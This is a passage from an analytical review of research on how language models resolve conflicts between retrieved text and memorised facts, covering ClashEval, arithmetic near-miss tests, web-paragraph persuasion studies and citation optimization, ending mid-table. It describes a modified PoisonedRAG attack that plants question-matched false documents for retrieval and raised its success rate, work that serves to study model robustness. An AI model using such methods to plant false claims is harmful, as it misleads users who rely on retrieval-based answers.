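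In other families the same prose often had the opposite effect. It lowered adoption by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, while the coherent passage raised adoption by 27 and 19 points, so length alone cannot explain the passage's effect on these two models. The comparison is a little loose, because the passage test covered all six kinds of fact and scored what the models wrote, while the prose test covered only capitals and checked which of two cities a model rated more probable. It is still the most direct evidence here that a coherent passage has an effect that added text alone does not.

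Two further checks on the Pythia models suggest that the plant-cell prose does not make the claim more believable to them. When the prose came before the claim instead of after it, Pythia 2.8B chose the false capital only 40.7% of the time, so the position of the added text mattered as well as its amount. Fouilhé and colleagues also changed "is" to "is not", so that the sentence denied that the city was the capital. With the prose in between, Pythia 2.8B still preferred that city to the true capital in 64% of cases, which means it was picking up the name from the prompt regardless of what the sentence said about it. The smallest Pythia, with 160 million parameters, chose the named city about 96% of the time whether the sentence affirmed or denied the claim. Pythia 12B did much better when the claim stood directly before the question, with its rate of choosing the named city falling from 51%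 to 9%.

Coherent passages also tend to repeat their answer. In one version of the Néma passage, four of the five sentences call the town the capital. Such repetition adds no evidence, but it strongly swayed the Pythia models. Fouilhé and colleagues placed the false sentence before the question once, twice, four times or eight times. With two copies, every size of Pythia chose the false capital 85% to 97% of the time, and further copies added little. Repetition could therefore account for most of a coherent passage's effect on these models. The researchers ran this test only on Pythia, so we don't know how much repetition contributes in Qwen3 or Ministral-3, where the plant-cell prose had a very different effect.

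The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and put the question in five ways. When they asked Qwen3-14B directly for the capital, it never preferred the memorised answer. When they had it complete "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it preferred the memorised answer 95.0% of the time. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. GPT-2 varied much less, by 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points across the five wordings.

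Part of this is plausibly because people write "of course" before familiar facts, so a program that continues text is more likely to complete the phrase with the familiar answer. But a firm belief about Poland would survive a change in wording, and the largest swing from wording (95 points) is well above the largest gain from a coherent passage (57 points). An effect of coherence measured with one wording could therefore shrink or grow with another. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model, and their data support this.

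They fed every model the raw text, without the formatting that assistants normally receive, and allowed ten tokens for an answer. This kept the comparison equal, and the models received no instruction to believe the text. It also prevented reasoning models from reasoning, so they may do better in ordinary use.

Fouilhé and colleagues also examined when the choice between the two answers becomes visible inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. They used a technique called the logit lens to apply the final answering step to the output of every earlier layer, then compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals over 500 prompts for each condition. In all the model families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which fits earlier work that located the final step of factual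 recall late in the network. The result does not show whether a model assesses the text before that point. The measurements compared only plain with negated sentences, and sentences with and without the plant-cell prose, so they do not cover coherent passages.

### Leftover clues, filters and machine-written prose

Entity substitution can leave clues to the original answer, as the mention of the Washington Monument did. A false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" leaves only the country's name as a clue. The gains that Fouilhé and colleagues measured from such a sentence to a paragraph must therefore have another cause.

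In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the original text remained. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, including the Apollo programme, and replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Rules kept each invented version consistent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the number of casualties and events stayed in order. A Claude model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people corrected them in about 200 hours of work. Nine models then answered 12 questions on each article, in its real form and in ten invented ones. Answers were marked against the version the model was given.

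Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, answered 95.7% of questions correctly on the real articles and 92.3% on the wholly invented ones. The drop was statistically significant and amounts to 78% more errors, but the model still followed the text on most questions when the substitutions were thorough. Across the nine models, accuracy fell most on questions that required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B lost three to four percentage points at every setting of reasoning effort, so longer reasoning did not remove the gap.

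As Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the details, the models' accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. They attribute the drop to conflict, because a half-changed article makes unfamiliar statements about familiar people and places. A wholly invented article contradicts little that the model knows. This supports the suspicion that models in the older experiments were reacting to leftover clues. Those experiments changed one answer and left everything else in place, which is close to the worst case for a model that knows the subject.

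A model confused by such a text does not necessarily repeat the old fact. When the nine models wrongly answered a reasoning question about a wholly invented document, they gave the answer from the real article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. T5 gave the memorised answer far more often in 2021, but the situations differ because a document that never mentions Apollo gives a model little reason to recall the moon landings. A partly changed document would be a fairer test of recall.

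Xie and colleagues dropped answers that a model held loosely, which made their models look harder to sway than they would be on arbitrary questions. They also dropped passages that failed to support their intended answer, which made contrary evidence look more effective than much of what a search would return. The filters left each model with its own set of questions, so part of the difference between GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B may come from the questions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all 31 models the same prompts without filtering, so some models were tested on facts they didn't know. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models could name none of the books' authors unaided, so a false author contradicted nothing they knew. The researchers measured this knowledge separately by asking each question without any contrary text.

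A model may also accept a machine-written passage more readily because it resembles text the model would write. In a trial with 1,000 cases, Xie and colleagues found that models accepted contrary passages by GPT-4 as readily as those by ChatGPT, but the trial included no human-written passages. Tighidet and colleagues come closer to a control, since their real and invented documents share the same Wikipedia sentences and differ only in the details. Neither study compares a person's version of a false claim with a model's version of the same length, which would settle the matter.

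### Whether the pieces support one another

Two experiments changed how well the statements in a text connect while leaving much of the rest alone. The first, by Xie and colleagues, used StrategyQA, where the evidence for an answer consists of several separate facts. ChatGPT read a passage that joined these facts alongside an opposing passage, and chose between them. The researchers then listed the same facts as separate items and left the opposing passage whole. ChatGPT switched to the opposing passage in 38.2% of cases. The facts were the same and the length was almost the same, so neither explains the switch. Some of the answers might have changed on a second reading anyway, but how the facts were divided up would not matter to a reader who weighed them.

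Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mutual support directly in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?* They used questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding the state where a drug-store chain does business when the question identifies the company only by its chief executive. Borrowing a standard from criminal law, they called a set of sentences a chain of evidence if it was relevant to the question and its parts connected. GPT-4o checked that the sentences covered what the question asked for, the people and things it mentioned, and the relations between them. This yielded 1,336 questions, each with a complete chain of about four sentences.

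They broke each chain by deleting a key sentence or by replacing a specific name with a vaguer expression. They also made a false version of every text by replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as the United States with Canada. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, received the resulting texts, sometimes with irrelevant text mixed in.

| Evidence | True version: correct answers | False version: models misled |
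|---|---|---|
| Complete chain | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| Key sentence deleted | 69.5% | 64.8% |
| Specific name made vaguer | 75.7% | 69.2% |

A complete chain helped a false answer almost as much as a true one. Deleting a sentence weakened true evidence by 22.5 points and false evidence by 20.6, while using vaguer names weakened them by 16.3 and 16.2. Deletion also shortens the text, so the results for vaguer names are a better measure of how much connection matters at a similar length. These results still mix coherence with detail, because vaguer names also make the text less specific.

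The models had reason to prefer the complete chains, since a text with a missing link no longer implies its answer. They had little except their own knowledge to help them reject a false chain, and Chang and colleagues did not first check what the models knew about each question. The researchers suggest that this knowledge explains why false chains succeeded 6.6 points less often than true ones. That margin is small, but the questions were so obscure that a well-informed person might not do much better without looking something up.

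An attacker can exploit this preference without knowing much about the model. Chang and colleagues modified PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants false documents where a search will find them, so that the documents covered the things and relations named in the question. The attack's success rate rose by an average of 11 percentage points across the five models, and from 49% to 62% for GPT-4.

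## Experiments that move the claim away from the known fact

Most researchers who rewrote contrary passages swapped one answer for another of the same type, such as Canada for the United States, without controlling how far apart the two were. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, kept each document nearly unchanged and moved the stated answer away from the true one in steps. Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Meta's Llama-3. Newer models have replaced all six, but few later studies have varied the distance as systematically.

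### The altered documents

The paper reports 1,294 questions, although the six sets it lists add up to 1,278. GPT-4o wrote the questions from existing pages. The 249 drug questions come from UpToDate, a medical reference site, and ask for doses in milligrams. Another 238 ask for a figure from an Associated Press story from March 2024, and 191 ask for an Olympic record. The other 600 ask for a year, a person's name or a place from a Wikipedia article.

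Wu and colleagues made ten false versions of each dose, record and news figure by multiplying the true value by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. They describe shifting years by up to 100 in steps of 20, but their printed example has shifts of 11 and 77, so the steps they used are unclear. They changed names, like places, in three steps they call slight, significant and comical. Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface.

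This makes about 9,980 false documents against 1,278 true ones, so an average over all of them mostly rewards distrusting the document. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) illustrates the problem in a comparison of methods for handling conflicts on ClashEval. With a Llama model, a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of questions beat the paper's proposed system, but it scored 53.9 points lower on the unaltered documents.

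### Five questions put to GPT-4o

The ClashEval paper includes GPT-4o's answers to five questions. The model answered all five correctly when the document was correct. The table shows some of its responses to false documents.

| Question and listed answer | GPT-4o's own answer | False versions it adopted | False versions it did not adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation (30 mg) | 20 mg | 45 mg | 3, 12 and 300 mg |
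| Olympic record, men's 10,000 m speed skating (49.45 s) | 49.45 s | 19.618 s, 1:13.567, 8:10.450 | 4.904 s |
| Year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a House committee (1976) | 1975 | 1965 | 1899, 1987, 2053 |
| Whitney Jones's doubles partner at a 2007 tournament (Sandy Gumulya) | Tatiana Poutchek | Sandra Gumulya | Sandy Bubbleyumya |
| Birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov (Simferopol) | Kharkiv | Sevastopol | Simpsonsopolis |

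The standard example is olanzapine, for which GPT-4o adopted a maximum dose of 45 mg but refused one of 300 mg. The model's own answer, 20 mg, was also wrong. It refused 12 mg even though 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, possibly because doctors commonly prescribe up to 20 mg a day, which would make a maximum of 12 mg strange. A reader who knew this would judge a proposed maximum by what it implies as well as by its distance from 20 mg.

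GPT-4o accepted a tenfold error in the skating example, but this is weak counterevidence because the listed record is impossible and the tenfold time, 8:10.450, is the least absurd figure in the row. A skater would have to travel at about 730 km/h to cover 10,000 metres in the listed 49.45 seconds, and the real race takes more than twelve minutes. The printed multiples also don't match the listed record, since they imply 49.045 seconds. Adopting 19.618 seconds is better evidence of gullibility, because that skater would be faster than sound.

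In the last two rows, GPT-4o read "Sandy Bubbleyumya" and answered Sandy Gumulya, and it read "Simpsonsopolis" and answered Simferopol. Both answers are correct, and both differ from the ones it gave without a document. It may have inferred them from the rest of the passage or from the distorted name's resemblance to the real one. A model that rejects an absurd claim therefore does not necessarily return to its prior answer.

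### How far adoption falls, and selectivity

Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results to measure how adoption falls as the document's answer moves away from the truth. Models that did better overall had a lower starting rate of adoption, and their rate fell more steeply. At the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less than GPT-4o.

A reader with good judgment would also adopt claims less often the further they were from the known fact, but this decline means that an overall adoption rate depends on which errors the experimenter chose. If the experiment had used only the multiples 0.8 and 1.2, GPT-4o would presumably have adopted false figures more often than it did across the full range.

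The paper reports both rates needed to assess selectivity. The first column below covers cases where only the document was right, and the next two cover cases where only the model was right.

| Model | Adopted the right document | Adopted the wrong document | Kept its own right answer | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.5% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 48.0 |
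| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 38.8% | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 32.7% | 29.5 |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 23.7% | 21.5 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often. GPT-4o accepted incorrect ones about twice as often as Claude Opus did, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in selectivity.

Elsewhere the paper reports a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o, half the rates in the table. It defines context bias as the chance of a wrong answer when the model was right and the document wrong. The table's rates of 31.3% and 60.8% fit that definition, so they are the ones to quote. The lower figures seem to come from dividing by the total of both groups of cases. The paper's accuracy figures support this explanation, since Claude Opus's 74.3% is the plain average of 58.5% and 90.1%.

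As in other tests of selectivity, the two rates come from different questions, so a high score does not prove that a model detected anything wrong with a text. For example, news questions contribute mostly to the first rate, because GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of them correctly without a document. The documents also differ in quality, because the right ones are unedited and the wrong ones contain an edit.

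### Confidence, instructions and extra documents

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence before it saw a document, using the average probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. They could do this only for models whose word probabilities were available. In all six sets of questions, the more confident the model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer. Adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in confidence (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45).

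Even on the steepest of these slopes, a rise in confidence from 20% to 90% would lower adoption by only about 32 points. This may be partly because the probabilities were a poor guide to whether the model was right. Llama-3 gave its own answers an average probability of 73% but was right 23% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 85% on personal names and was right on 45% of them, while on sports records it averaged 50% and was right on 63%. Wu and colleagues still improved accuracy by using these probabilities to decide which answer to keep.

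The wording of the prompt also affected the results. The standard prompt, modelled on popular software for building retrieval systems, told the model to use the retrieved text to answer. A strict version forbade it to use previous knowledge, and a loose version asked for reasonable judgement based on what it knew. With the loose prompt, a GPT-4 model adopted the document's answer less often, and adoption dropped more steeply as its confidence rose. Some of the 60.8% for GPT-4o therefore probably reflects obedience to the prompt. A model told to use the document may repeat a wrong dose without assessing whether it is right.

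Adding four more documents on similar subjects made GPT-4o more selective and Claude Opus less selective. GPT-4o's adoption of wrong documents fell from 58.2% in a new single-document run to 38.3%, while its adoption of right ones fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%, so its selectivity rose from 32.1 to 48.5 points. Claude Opus's adoption of wrong documents fell from 28.7% to 23.7%, but its adoption of right ones fell further, from 90.1% to 77.8%, so its selectivity fell from 61.4 to 54.1 points.

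### Substitutes that fit the question better

An older result seems to point the other way. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi noted that random swaps can be silly even when the type is right. One swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about whom the Lions played on Thanksgiving. So they tried better-matched substitutes, using answers from AmbigQA that are correct under another reading of the question and answers from SituatedQA that are correct at a later date. Their model, Fusion-in-Decoder, reads up to 100 retrieved passages at once.

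They expected the model to accept these substitutes more readily than random swaps, but it returned to the original answer more often. The table gives the results when the substitute replaced the original answer in every passage that had contained it.

| Questions | Substitute | Gave the original answer | Gave the substitute | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Random | 2.4% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
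| AmbigQA | Valid for another reading | 5.8% | 63.2% | 8.4% |
| SituatedQA | Random | 4.7% | 39.5% | 10.5% |
| SituatedQA | Valid at a later date | 14.5% | 58.2% | 20.0% |

The SituatedQA result is ambiguous. The model returned to the original answer more often with the better substitute than with the random one, but it also adopted the better substitute much more often. Both rates could rise because fewer responses matched neither answer. The percentages also come from small counts, 8 of 55 questions for the later answers and 2 of 43 for the random ones, and the different totals suggest that the two rows may not cover the same questions.

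Chen, Zhang and Choi traced the return of old answers to the final stage of training, in which the model learned to answer a set of questions. Like Longpre and colleagues, they separated test questions whose answers had also appeared in that set from the others. With AmbigQA substitutes, the memorization ratio was 10.2% for the familiar answers and 1.6%, a single question, for the rest. This is good evidence about where the old answers came from, but it does not fully explain why better substitutes brought them back. The researchers suggest that the two datasets contain more familiar answers than the full set of questions. That is true of SituatedQA (94.6% against 85.9%), but AmbigQA has fewer (78.4%).

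Another explanation may suit AmbigQA better. Its substitutes sometimes take a different form from the original answer, such as "76th season" instead of "1995". Such a substitute reads badly when pasted into a sentence about "the 1995 Bills", so one that fits the question better can fit its sentence worse.

When only half of the passages carried a substitute, the memorization ratio for unfamiliar answers on the full set of questions was 55.1% with AmbigQA substitutes and 61.8% with random ones. Here the better-matched AmbigQA answers were somewhat more persuasive, as the researchers had expected. The experiment is weak evidence against the pattern in ClashEval, because it used a 2021 model that mostly copied from its passages and much of the surprising result depends on a handful of questions.

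### Near misses in arithmetic

ClashEval and the older experiment put the false answer into a passage written for the true one. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, removed the passage and gave models an arithmetic problem with a proposed answer, presented either as a tool's output or as a remark by the user. For example, the tool might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. They tested nine open models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, most with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

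The researchers first had each model attempt every problem 48 times without help to measure its success rate on each one. Then they showed it a correct answer or a near miss.

On problems that models almost never solved alone, a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. It lowered the share from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 40.8% on problems they had always solved. Eight of the nine models each had a single threshold, at an unaided success rate between 16% and 47%, above which a wrong answer hurt rather than helped.

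A wrong number can help a model that has no idea of the answer by indicating roughly where the answer lies. Kawada and Kellis found that showing a model one value also raised the probability of other values, often including the correct one. A competent model gains nothing from this and may copy the error. Kawada and Kellis conclude that no fixed policy of trusting or ignoring a source is best for any of the nine models, because a source of the same reliability helps on hard problems and harms on easy ones.

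*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) suggests that the same happens with newer commercial models. It compared how many errors models reported with and without a count in the prompt. When the count was two too high, GPT-5.4 repeated it every time. Without a count, GPT-5.4 had reported 7.3 errors too many on average, so the false number brought its average closer to the truth. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 0.2 errors too many on average without a count and 2.0 too many with the false one. The two Gemini models never repeated the number. The experiment did not vary how far the false count was from the truth, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.4 would have rejected a more extreme one.

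### Distance and plausibility pulled apart

Kawada and Kellis also separated distance from plausibility, which ClashEval could not do. For each problem, they compared the wrong answer a model gave most often on its own with other wrong answers that were about as far from the truth and as easy to reject by the last digit. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common error 65.4% of the time and the matched errors 6.4% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted theirs 99% of the time, against 63% to 66% for the matched errors. All nine models showed the effect, but its size varied widely.

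This fits the idea that a claim persuades a model more when the model already finds it probable. A rational reader would do that too, so Kawada and Kellis measured how strongly each model's first opinion carried over into its final one. A reader following Bayes' rule would give the original odds a weight of 1, but the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model at first thought one answer 100 times as probable as another, that lead counted as only about 2.5 to 1 at the lowest weight and 20 to 1 at the highest.

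In the dose example, the page giving 300 mg raised the odds for that figure 180-fold, which was too little to overcome a lead of 9,000 to 1 for 30 mg. A discount weight of 0.5 shrinks that lead to about 95 to 1, so the reader switches to 300 mg. A model like this still prefers near misses to wild errors, as ClashEval found, but it accepts too many wild errors.

The discount was steeper when the number came from a tool. The weights ran from 0.00 to 0.44 for numbers from a tool and from 0.30 to 0.85 for numbers from the user. Gemma-4-E4B had a weight of zero with a tool, so its earlier estimate of which answers were likely had no influence.

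All twelve models in the study, including three Ministral models, also did word problems. Of the false answers, they accepted near misses most often and answers wrong by a factor of ten least often. No document surrounded these answers, so part of the decline in ClashEval probably reflects the claim itself and not just its poor fit with the text. However, unlike a bare question about a record, a word problem supplies figures that limit how large the answer can be.

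Models sometimes adopt a claim that they judge false when asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis gave models a list of short logical conditions and a proposed solution that broke at least one of them. All twelve models adopted the broken solutions in 93% to 100% of trials. When a separate prompt asked them to check the same solutions and let them write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%. Qwen3-32B rejected every solution when checking, although it had adopted them all when solving.

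Longer reasoning might close this gap, but most of the models reasoned only briefly. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer of the 4,096 tokens available for reasoning. Gemma-4-31B used more, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its reasoning was short and 21% of the time when it was long.

These are open models working on synthetic problems. Nobody seems to have rerun ClashEval's full scale on the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) covers some of those models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it draws its false answers at random from the same category instead of placing them at chosen distances.

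### Distant advice among people

People also give advice less weight the further it lies from their own first estimate. Ilan Yaniv (2004) found this in *Receiving Other People's Advice* by having people make estimates, showing them someone else's and letting them revise. Those who knew more about the subject also discounted advice more.

People tend to favour their own judgement over advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) mentions one explanation from the literature, that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's.

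Psychologists usually measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 1850, hears 1900 and settles on 1860 has given the advice a weight of 0.2. ClashEval records whether a model's final answer matches its own first answer, the document's or neither, so it has no category for compromises. In the committee example, GPT-4o first said 1975, read 1987 and answered 1977, which is a weight of about 0.17, but the benchmark counts this as "neither". The 1977 answer may be an accident, but counting compromises would show whether some "neither" responses are cautious revisions.

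People and models both give less weight to distant claims and to claims about things they know well. But people start by underweighting the other person's view, while the nine models tested on arithmetic underweighted their own.

### What the distance measures

ClashEval's measure of distance has a more basic ambiguity. Wu and colleagues describe it as the gap between the document's answer and the model's own, but in the note to their graph they define it as the gap between the document's answer and the correct one. The two gaps are the same only when the model's own answer is correct, and GPT-4o answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. For olanzapine, a document's figure of 45 mg is 1.5 times the correct limit but 2.25 times the limit GPT-4o gave.

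Moving the answer also changes how well it fits the rest of the document. A page on a drug usually mentions starting doses and tablet sizes, and a limit of 300 mg looks wrong beside them even to a reader who has never heard of the drug. A changed time in a table of Olympic records would stand out in the same way. So a model might reject the most extreme answers because it knows the subject or because it notices the mismatch, and the results do not distinguish the two. An experimenter could separate these causes by rewriting the whole document to suit each false answer, so that a limit of 300 mg came with 50 mg tablets and a matching starting dose. If adoption then stayed high however far the answer was from the known fact, the mismatch would explain most of the earlier rejections.

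The comical names add another cue. "Blob Lawnface" is unlikely to be anyone's name, so a model can reject it without knowing the right answer. Néma is about as far from Paris as an answer can be, but it is a real town and its name doesn't look like a joke, as Miameme does.

ClashEval also doesn't measure how models treat correct answers that are far from their own. Suppose a model answers that a limit is 3 mg, then reads a correct page that gives it as 30 mg. A model that ignores distant figures would reject this correction as firmly as it rejects 300 mg when its own correct answer is 30 mg. ClashEval's graph can't reveal this because it plots every correct document at a distance of zero. GPT-4o accepted 90.3% of correct documents when its own answer was wrong, but the published figures don't show whether the other 9.7% were the corrections furthest from its first answer. The benchmark's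 records should be enough to check, since Wu and colleagues collected each model's answer with and without the document.

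## Studies of real web pages and human arguments

Experimenters wrote the false texts in ClashEval and the arithmetic tests by changing a known right answer by a chosen amount. Real web pages differ in many ways at once, and on many questions nobody can say which page is right. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used such pages in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to test which of two opposing paragraphs a model follows. The models they tested (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant) have long since been replaced, but later work on what sways models still cites the study.

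### Opposed paragraphs from a web search

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which people disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer or whether older people need less sleep. A second model turned each question into two statements, one for yes and one for no. The researchers searched Google for both, took the top 20 results for each, and cut every page down to the 512 tokens that best matched the question, leaving out the page's address, date and headings. Two models then judged which side each paragraph took, and the researchers dropped any paragraph on which the models disagreed. For LLaMA-2, this produced 2,208 paragraphs on 238 questions.

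In each trial, a model read one paragraph for yes and one for no and had to answer yes or no. The measure is the win-rate:

win-rate of a paragraph = trials in which the model gives the paragraph's answer ÷ all trials against paragraphs for the other answer

Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever text comes first or last. A paragraph for yes that is paired with six paragraphs for no therefore appears in 12 trials. If the model answers yes in nine of them, the paragraph's win-rate is 75%.

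When a model favors one page over another, the two pages may not actually disagree. For example, two pages on whether coral snakes live in Africa were both right, because one described the Old World species, which do live there, and the other described the American species, which live between North Carolina and Louisiana.

Wan and colleagues then looked for features that correlated with a high win-rate. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. Positive wording and predictable prose had small effects that varied from model to model. The best predictor was how closely the paragraph matched the question in meaning, according to a separate program. This held for every model except GPT-4, whose result rests on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

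### Adding a line, a reference or a tone

To test what affects a paragraph's win-rate, Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs arguing for "yes" and measured the change. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the paragraphs.

Four edits made a paragraph more relevant to the question, and these raised the win-rate substantially. In three of them, Claude Instant rewrote the paragraph around the question, added sentences full of related keywords, or added one sentence that made the answer obvious. In the fourth, the researchers added an opening line to state that the text was about the question, and repeated the question there. The other six edits added scientific references, extra information, or an author's name and phone number, or made the wording more confident, technical or objective. Their effects ranged from neutral to negative.

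The clearest fault in these results is that the one-line prefix sways the models. The prefix repeats the question and gives no evidence about the answer, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and a sound reader would ignore it. The sentence that makes the answer obvious does add a claim, though an unsupported one.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models neglect features that people find important, and that training may need to bring models closer to human judgement. But a reader who tracked the truth would have ignored several of the edits they tested. For one edit, they told Claude Instant to add six sentences that were unrelated to the question and would not influence the answer. For another, it had to add references without changing the content, and it had no way to look any up, so many were presumably invented. The added author and phone number were fake. People who trust a page more because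 of such additions are responding to how persuasive it looks, and a model that copied them would be easier to fool.

The prompt also told the models to use only the information in the two paragraphs. This suits a study of style because it keeps a model's prior views on aspartame out of the result. But it also removes the most important check on contrary evidence, which is whether the claim fits what the model learned in training. A text that wins under this instruction might still fail to overturn a firm prior answer.

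The study does not contradict the finding that coherent passages sway models more than bare statements, because its edits compared one full passage with a slightly different one. Nearly all of the paragraphs were already connected prose, about 365 words long on average, and further polishing may have little effect once a text is good enough. A passage that a model generates to support an answer is also relevant to the question by design, so part of its advantage may come from the relevance that Wan and colleagues measured.

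They also asked models to rate the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won, so finding out what sways a model requires testing it rather than relying on its ratings.

Triedman and Shmatikov object that the questions were not neutrally worded, which can tilt a model towards one answer. The objection is weaker for the edits, since the model was asked the same question with the edited paragraph and with the control.

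### What gets a page cited

Much of the newer research on page features comes from generative engine optimization, a trade in which companies pay for advice on how to appear in chatbots' answers. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) is the largest recent controlled test of this kind, with 252,000 trials on six models. All three researchers work at Sprinklr, a software company, and their paper includes a checklist for firms that want to be cited.

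The researchers started from 100 product reviews and replaced all the brand names with invented ones, so that models could not favour a familiar brand. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that had the same facts and nearly the same length but differed in one feature. The researchers gave a model both versions as search results, told it to use no prior knowledge, and recorded which one it cited first. About 86% of the answers cited only one page, so the page cited first was usually the only one cited.

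The table gives the odds that a model cites the first-named version before the other. Odds of 3 mean it does so about three times out of four.

| Feature | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed first, not second | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, not 2019 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 68.7 |
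| Contains the question's key terms | 40.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| Confident, not hedged | 4.8 | 754 | 599 | 10.6 |
| Supports its claims with evidence | 2.1 | over 10,000 | 8.0 | 46.3 |
| Free of contradictions | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Organised layout, not dense paragraphs | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. Only six of the 18 features had a statistically significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nine did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

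Contradictions had small estimated effects. In all six models, the effect of confidence was larger, even though a page that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere and a liar can easily sound confident. However, the hedged versions were extreme. One said that a vacuum cleaner "might possibly" clean with "what could be around" a certain suction, and a sensible shopper might also avoid such a page. Preferring recent reviews is reasonable too, because prices change, but anyone can put a new date on an old page.

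Confident wording and references didn't help in the test by Wan and colleagues, but that test recorded which answer a model chose, while this one recorded which page it cited. A model can cite a page first without accepting its claims. Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and argues that much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing up such outcomes. Relevance and position in the prompt had the most consistent effects in the review.

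Martinez also traces the claim that optimization can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%" to a 2024 paper in which GPT-3.5 wrote answers from five pages already in its prompt. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Martinez points out that the experiment did not strictly require the added statistics to be true, so the gain did not depend on anyone having checked them.

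### Clues about the source

Wan and colleagues tested models on web paragraphs without a web address or date, so the models had to judge the text alone. A reader of an actual page can also consider who published it and how often that publisher has been right. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models sensibly preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse that preference.

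Experimenters can also keep a false claim fixed and change only its apparent source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) presents a benchmark for systems that search repeatedly and then write a report. A model wrote the same false conclusion, with the same false figures, once as a forum post and once as a research paper. Real papers are right more often than forum posts, so it is reasonable to trust the paper more. But a language model can imitate a paper as easily as a post, so the form of a paper should count for less as imitations spread.

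Recognising a good source and relying on it are separate abilities. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had a better track record. They asked the models which source was more reliable. Separately, they asked which report to believe, then swapped the track records and asked again. If the reports differ in no other way, a sound reader believes the source with the better record both times, so the swap shifts its choices by 100 percentage points.

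| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when reports rested on independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

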